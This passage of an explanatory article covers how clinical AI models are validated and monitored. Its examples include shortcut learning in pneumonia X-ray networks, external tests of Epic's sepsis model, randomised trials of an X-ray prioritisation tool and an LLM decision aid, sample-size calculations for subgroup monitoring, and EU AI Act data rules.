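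| Trained on | AUC on held-out X-rays from the same source | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 (Mount Sinai), 0.725 (Indiana) |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 (NIH), 0.756 (Indiana) |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 (Indiana) |

The pooled score of 0.931 overstates the model's performance even at the training hospitals. The same model scored 0.733 on NIH patients alone and 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone. The pooled score is higher because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labelled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. In nearly three quarters of the pairs that the AUC compares, the ill patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from the NIH. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

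A network can learn such a rule because X-rays contain traces of where they were taken. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

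To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients in which 5% of patients had pneumonia overall. When both hospitals had that rate, the AUC was 0.739 on held-out patients from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC was 0.899 at the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The gain at the two hospitals clearly did not carry over to Indiana. It is less certain that the shortcut made the model worse there, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the confidence intervals for the two Indiana AUCs overlap.

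Testing at another hospital can't expose a shortcut that works everywhere, such as the chest drains in the earlier collapsed-lung example. As Zech and colleagues point out, a model that relies on drains may do well at other hospitals and still be of little use in diagnosis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 admissions to the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 (7%) of these admissions.

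Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUC of 0.63 at Michigan Medicine. Epic's own documents and earlier studies with other health systems had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 6,971 admissions (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). About one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Only 183 of those with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find each case that doctors might have overlooked.

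Much of the gap may come from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official clinical one and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh thought Epic's analysis measured something less useful, not that it was wrong. The fall in AUC therefore reflects both a different definition of sepsis and a different hospital, and the study can't separate their effects.

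Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals should do first (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). This doesn't answer the main findings, because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, and a higher threshold would have cut false alarms only by missing at least as many cases. Epic's other points are stronger. The model might have helped those 183 patients, and some hospitals would accept 38 assessments for each. A weak model can also be better than what it replaces, and Epic cited a preprint from Colorado in which the model was more accurate than the hospital system's existing warning score (MedCity News, 2021).

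Later studies found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on the hospital. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with higher rates of sepsis, cancer and multiple simultaneous illnesses. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that AUCs in outside tests ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

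Another Michigan team then tested the model using only data recorded before patients with sepsis had received treatment or tests, and it did no better than chance, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*. The researchers suspect that some of its inputs reflect doctors' own suspicions. Epic responded that other hospitals had linked the model to 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis and to antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). Both sides could be right, because an alert that repeats a doctor's suspicion may still get the rest of the team to act faster. Only a comparison of patients treated with and without the alert can show whether it does.

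### Later records and silent running

A hospital can test a model on its own later records, which cover the right patients and can show what has changed since training. Dockès and colleagues mention new diagnostic codes as one cause of change. The pandemic was a more dramatic cause, and no test on records from 2019 could have shown its effect on Epic's sepsis alerts. Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that the alerts jumped when the pandemic began, even though the hospitals had fewer patients.

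A local shortcut can also keep working in a hospital's later records. At Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues' network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with no errors, because the two used machines from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%, against 32.8%). A model that uses the type of machine to help predict pneumonia will keep that advantage in later records until the hospital replaces its machines.

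Past records may be more complete than the data a model has when it makes a prediction. For example, a laboratory result may arrive hours after the blood sample, and staff may correct an entry later. *Early prediction of in-hospital deterioration after emergency department admission* warns that models that do well on past records, including Epic's model, can lose much of their accuracy in live use, largely because of differences in patients, data quality and working practices. Silent running, in which the model makes live predictions that staff don't see, can measure this loss without exposing patients to the model's mistakes.

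Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. The new version sent alerts while the old one ran without sending any. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported, and the old version's was between 0.65 and 0.84.

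Local testing was still necessary. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system needed an alert threshold of 14 and another needed 37, on a scale of 0 to 100. The new version also gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis already met the definition by then, and the study excluded them. If they count as missed, the model caught 42% of cases there, not 60%. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case that occurred within 12 hours.

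The comparison may slightly favour the new version. A case counted as sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and antibiotics. A visible alert can prompt those orders and so create a recorded case that agrees with it, but a silent score can't. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the new version's accuracy, but they found that recorded sepsis rates stayed at their earlier level, which is evidence against a large effect. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated are missing from the results. Silent running can't recover them, because their recorded outcomes depend on doctors' past decisions, just as refused borrowers' outcomes depend on lenders' decisions.

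### When a correct prediction does not help

Suppose a hospital has 100 places on a programme to prevent readmission. One group of patients has an 80% risk of readmission, but their illness is so advanced that the programme lowers the risk only to 78%. Another group has a 30% risk, which the programme halves. If the hospital uses a model that predicts every risk exactly and gives places to the patients with the highest risk, all the places will go to the first group and the programme will prevent two readmissions. Giving the places to the second group would prevent 15.

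No test of prediction can show whether acting on the model's predictions helps patients, because the predictions can be correct even when acting on them doesn't help. Net benefit can't show this either, since it assumes a value for treating an ill person. Health IT Answers' *Lessons About Clinical AI* (2023) describes a randomised trial in four Swiss hospitals, where a programme that used the best-known model of readmission risk brought no benefit.

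### Faster reports, but no faster diagnosis

A trial of chest X-rays in England shows that a useful prediction can have no effect on the outcome that matters. In earlier tests, the AI tool had high sensitivity and specificity, according to *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by primary care doctors at five hospital trusts. On randomly chosen days, the tool marked suspicious X-rays for immediate reporting. On the other days it didn't change their priority, though staff could still see its findings.

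| Median time from X-ray to | With prioritisation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The tool saved about 13 hours in a process that took more than six weeks, and patients still had to wait for scans and appointments. Of 13,347 CT scans, only 172 took place on the same day as the X-ray. In an earlier study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients straight for a scan, and the median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues think the tool did not speed up reports enough to have a similar effect.

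The trial's conclusion that prioritisation has no impact is slightly too strong for time to diagnosis. There were only 558 cancers, and the confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, so a saving of about a week remains possible. The trial also can't show whether the tool helps staff read X-rays, because staff had its findings on all days.

### Better notes, but no clear gain in health

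*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, at 16 clinics in Kenya. Half worked with a language model that commented on their notes as they wrote them. Experts reviewed 2,000 visits and found that officers with the model had 1.74 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds of an appropriate treatment plan, compared with the other officers.

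Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore suggests that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Simulations suggested that detecting a modest change in rare, serious outcomes such as death or hospital admission would take more than 100,000 patients.

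Part of the explanation may be that officers often did not follow the advice. Experts rated the model's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of 1,000 cases with its most serious alerts. The officers followed it fully in 19.5% of those cases and not at all in 23.2%. A test of the advice alone would have measured its quality but not how often officers followed it.

When staff rarely use a tool, a fair comparison still includes everyone in both arms of the trial, whether or not staff used the tool on them. StatsChat (2026) discusses a trial of an AI stethoscope that doctors seldom used. Researchers compared patients examined with it to similar patients in the control group, and found that the examined patients were diagnosed with heart valve disease at nearly twice the rate. StatsChat points out that this comparison is no longer randomised and depends on how well the researchers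 could match the two groups.

### Monitoring after release

A successful trial covers one version of a model, at certain sites, for a limited time, so hospitals need to keep checking the model after the trial ends. Alert rates are available immediately and can give an early warning, as they did at the start of the pandemic, but hospitals can't tell from them whether the alerts are right. For that they need patient outcomes, which take time to collect, often longest for the cases that were missed. In the English trial, the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 38 days when both the tool and the human reader had found something abnormal, and 177 days when neither had. A check after three months would include most of the cancers that both had flagged but few of those that neither had, so the tool's sensitivity would look too high.

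Using the model also changes the outcomes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are about to develop sepsis, and a model flags 90 of them along with 150 others. If treatment prevents half of the 90 cases, the records will show 55 cases, of which the model flagged 45. Its measured sensitivity falls from 90% to 82%, and the share of flagged patients with sepsis falls from 37.5% to 19%. The 45 patients whose sepsis was prevented look like false alarms, so these figures could lead a hospital to switch off a model that was working.

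Alerts that prompt extra cultures and antibiotics can bias the figures in the other direction, and Wong, Currey and colleagues say the problem has no standard solution. A hospital could withhold alerts from a small random share of patients to learn what happens without them, but this is hard to justify once a trial has shown that the alerts save lives.

### How long a small group takes to show a problem

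Suppose a model should detect 90% of cases, and the hospital wants to notice if this falls to 80% in one group. With $p_0$ = 0.9 and $p_1$ = 0.8, the number of ill people needed from that group is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2=\left(\frac{1.645\times 0.3+0.842\times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2\approx 69$$

Here $z_\alpha$ = 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and $z_\beta$ = 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. If the group makes up 2% of all cases, the hospital needs 69/0.02 = 3,450 cases in total. Michigan had 2,552 sepsis cases in ten and a half months, so it would need about 14 months to collect that many. By then the model would have missed about 14 of the group's 69 cases instead of seven.

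This assumes that the hospital knows the original 90% exactly. If that figure also comes from a sample, the comparison needs about 155 ill people from the group before the drop and another 155 after it. Finding each set of 155 would take 7,750 cases, or more than two and a half years at Michigan. Monitoring several groups, or repeating the test every month, requires even more cases. Hospitals can shorten the wait by pooling their data, as long as the model fails in the same way at each one.

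### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates the data used for high-risk systems, which include AI-enabled medical devices (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). *Article 10* requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Where applicable, the data must have appropriate statistical properties for the groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting of that use, to the extent that the intended purpose requires it. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which covers amendments up to 27 July 2026, summarises the duty similarly.

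The 2026 amendments postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Medical technologies fall under the later date and must also meet the EU's rules for medical devices (MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* (2026)). A pending proposal would make the device rules the main framework.

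According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments also added Article 4a, which gives developers a legal basis for using special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. A developer can't compare a model's accuracy across ethnic groups without knowing which group each person belongs to.

Article 10's requirements on representativeness cover the make-up of the data and set no minimum accuracy for any group. Representative data can still include too few cases to test the model on a small group. A sample like Michigan's, with 2,552 sepsis cases, would contain only 51 from a group that accounts for 2% of cases, fewer than the 69 needed above. A developer who wants to detect such a failure has to collect extra cases from the group. The Act allows this, because a combination of datasets can meet the requirements even if no single one does.
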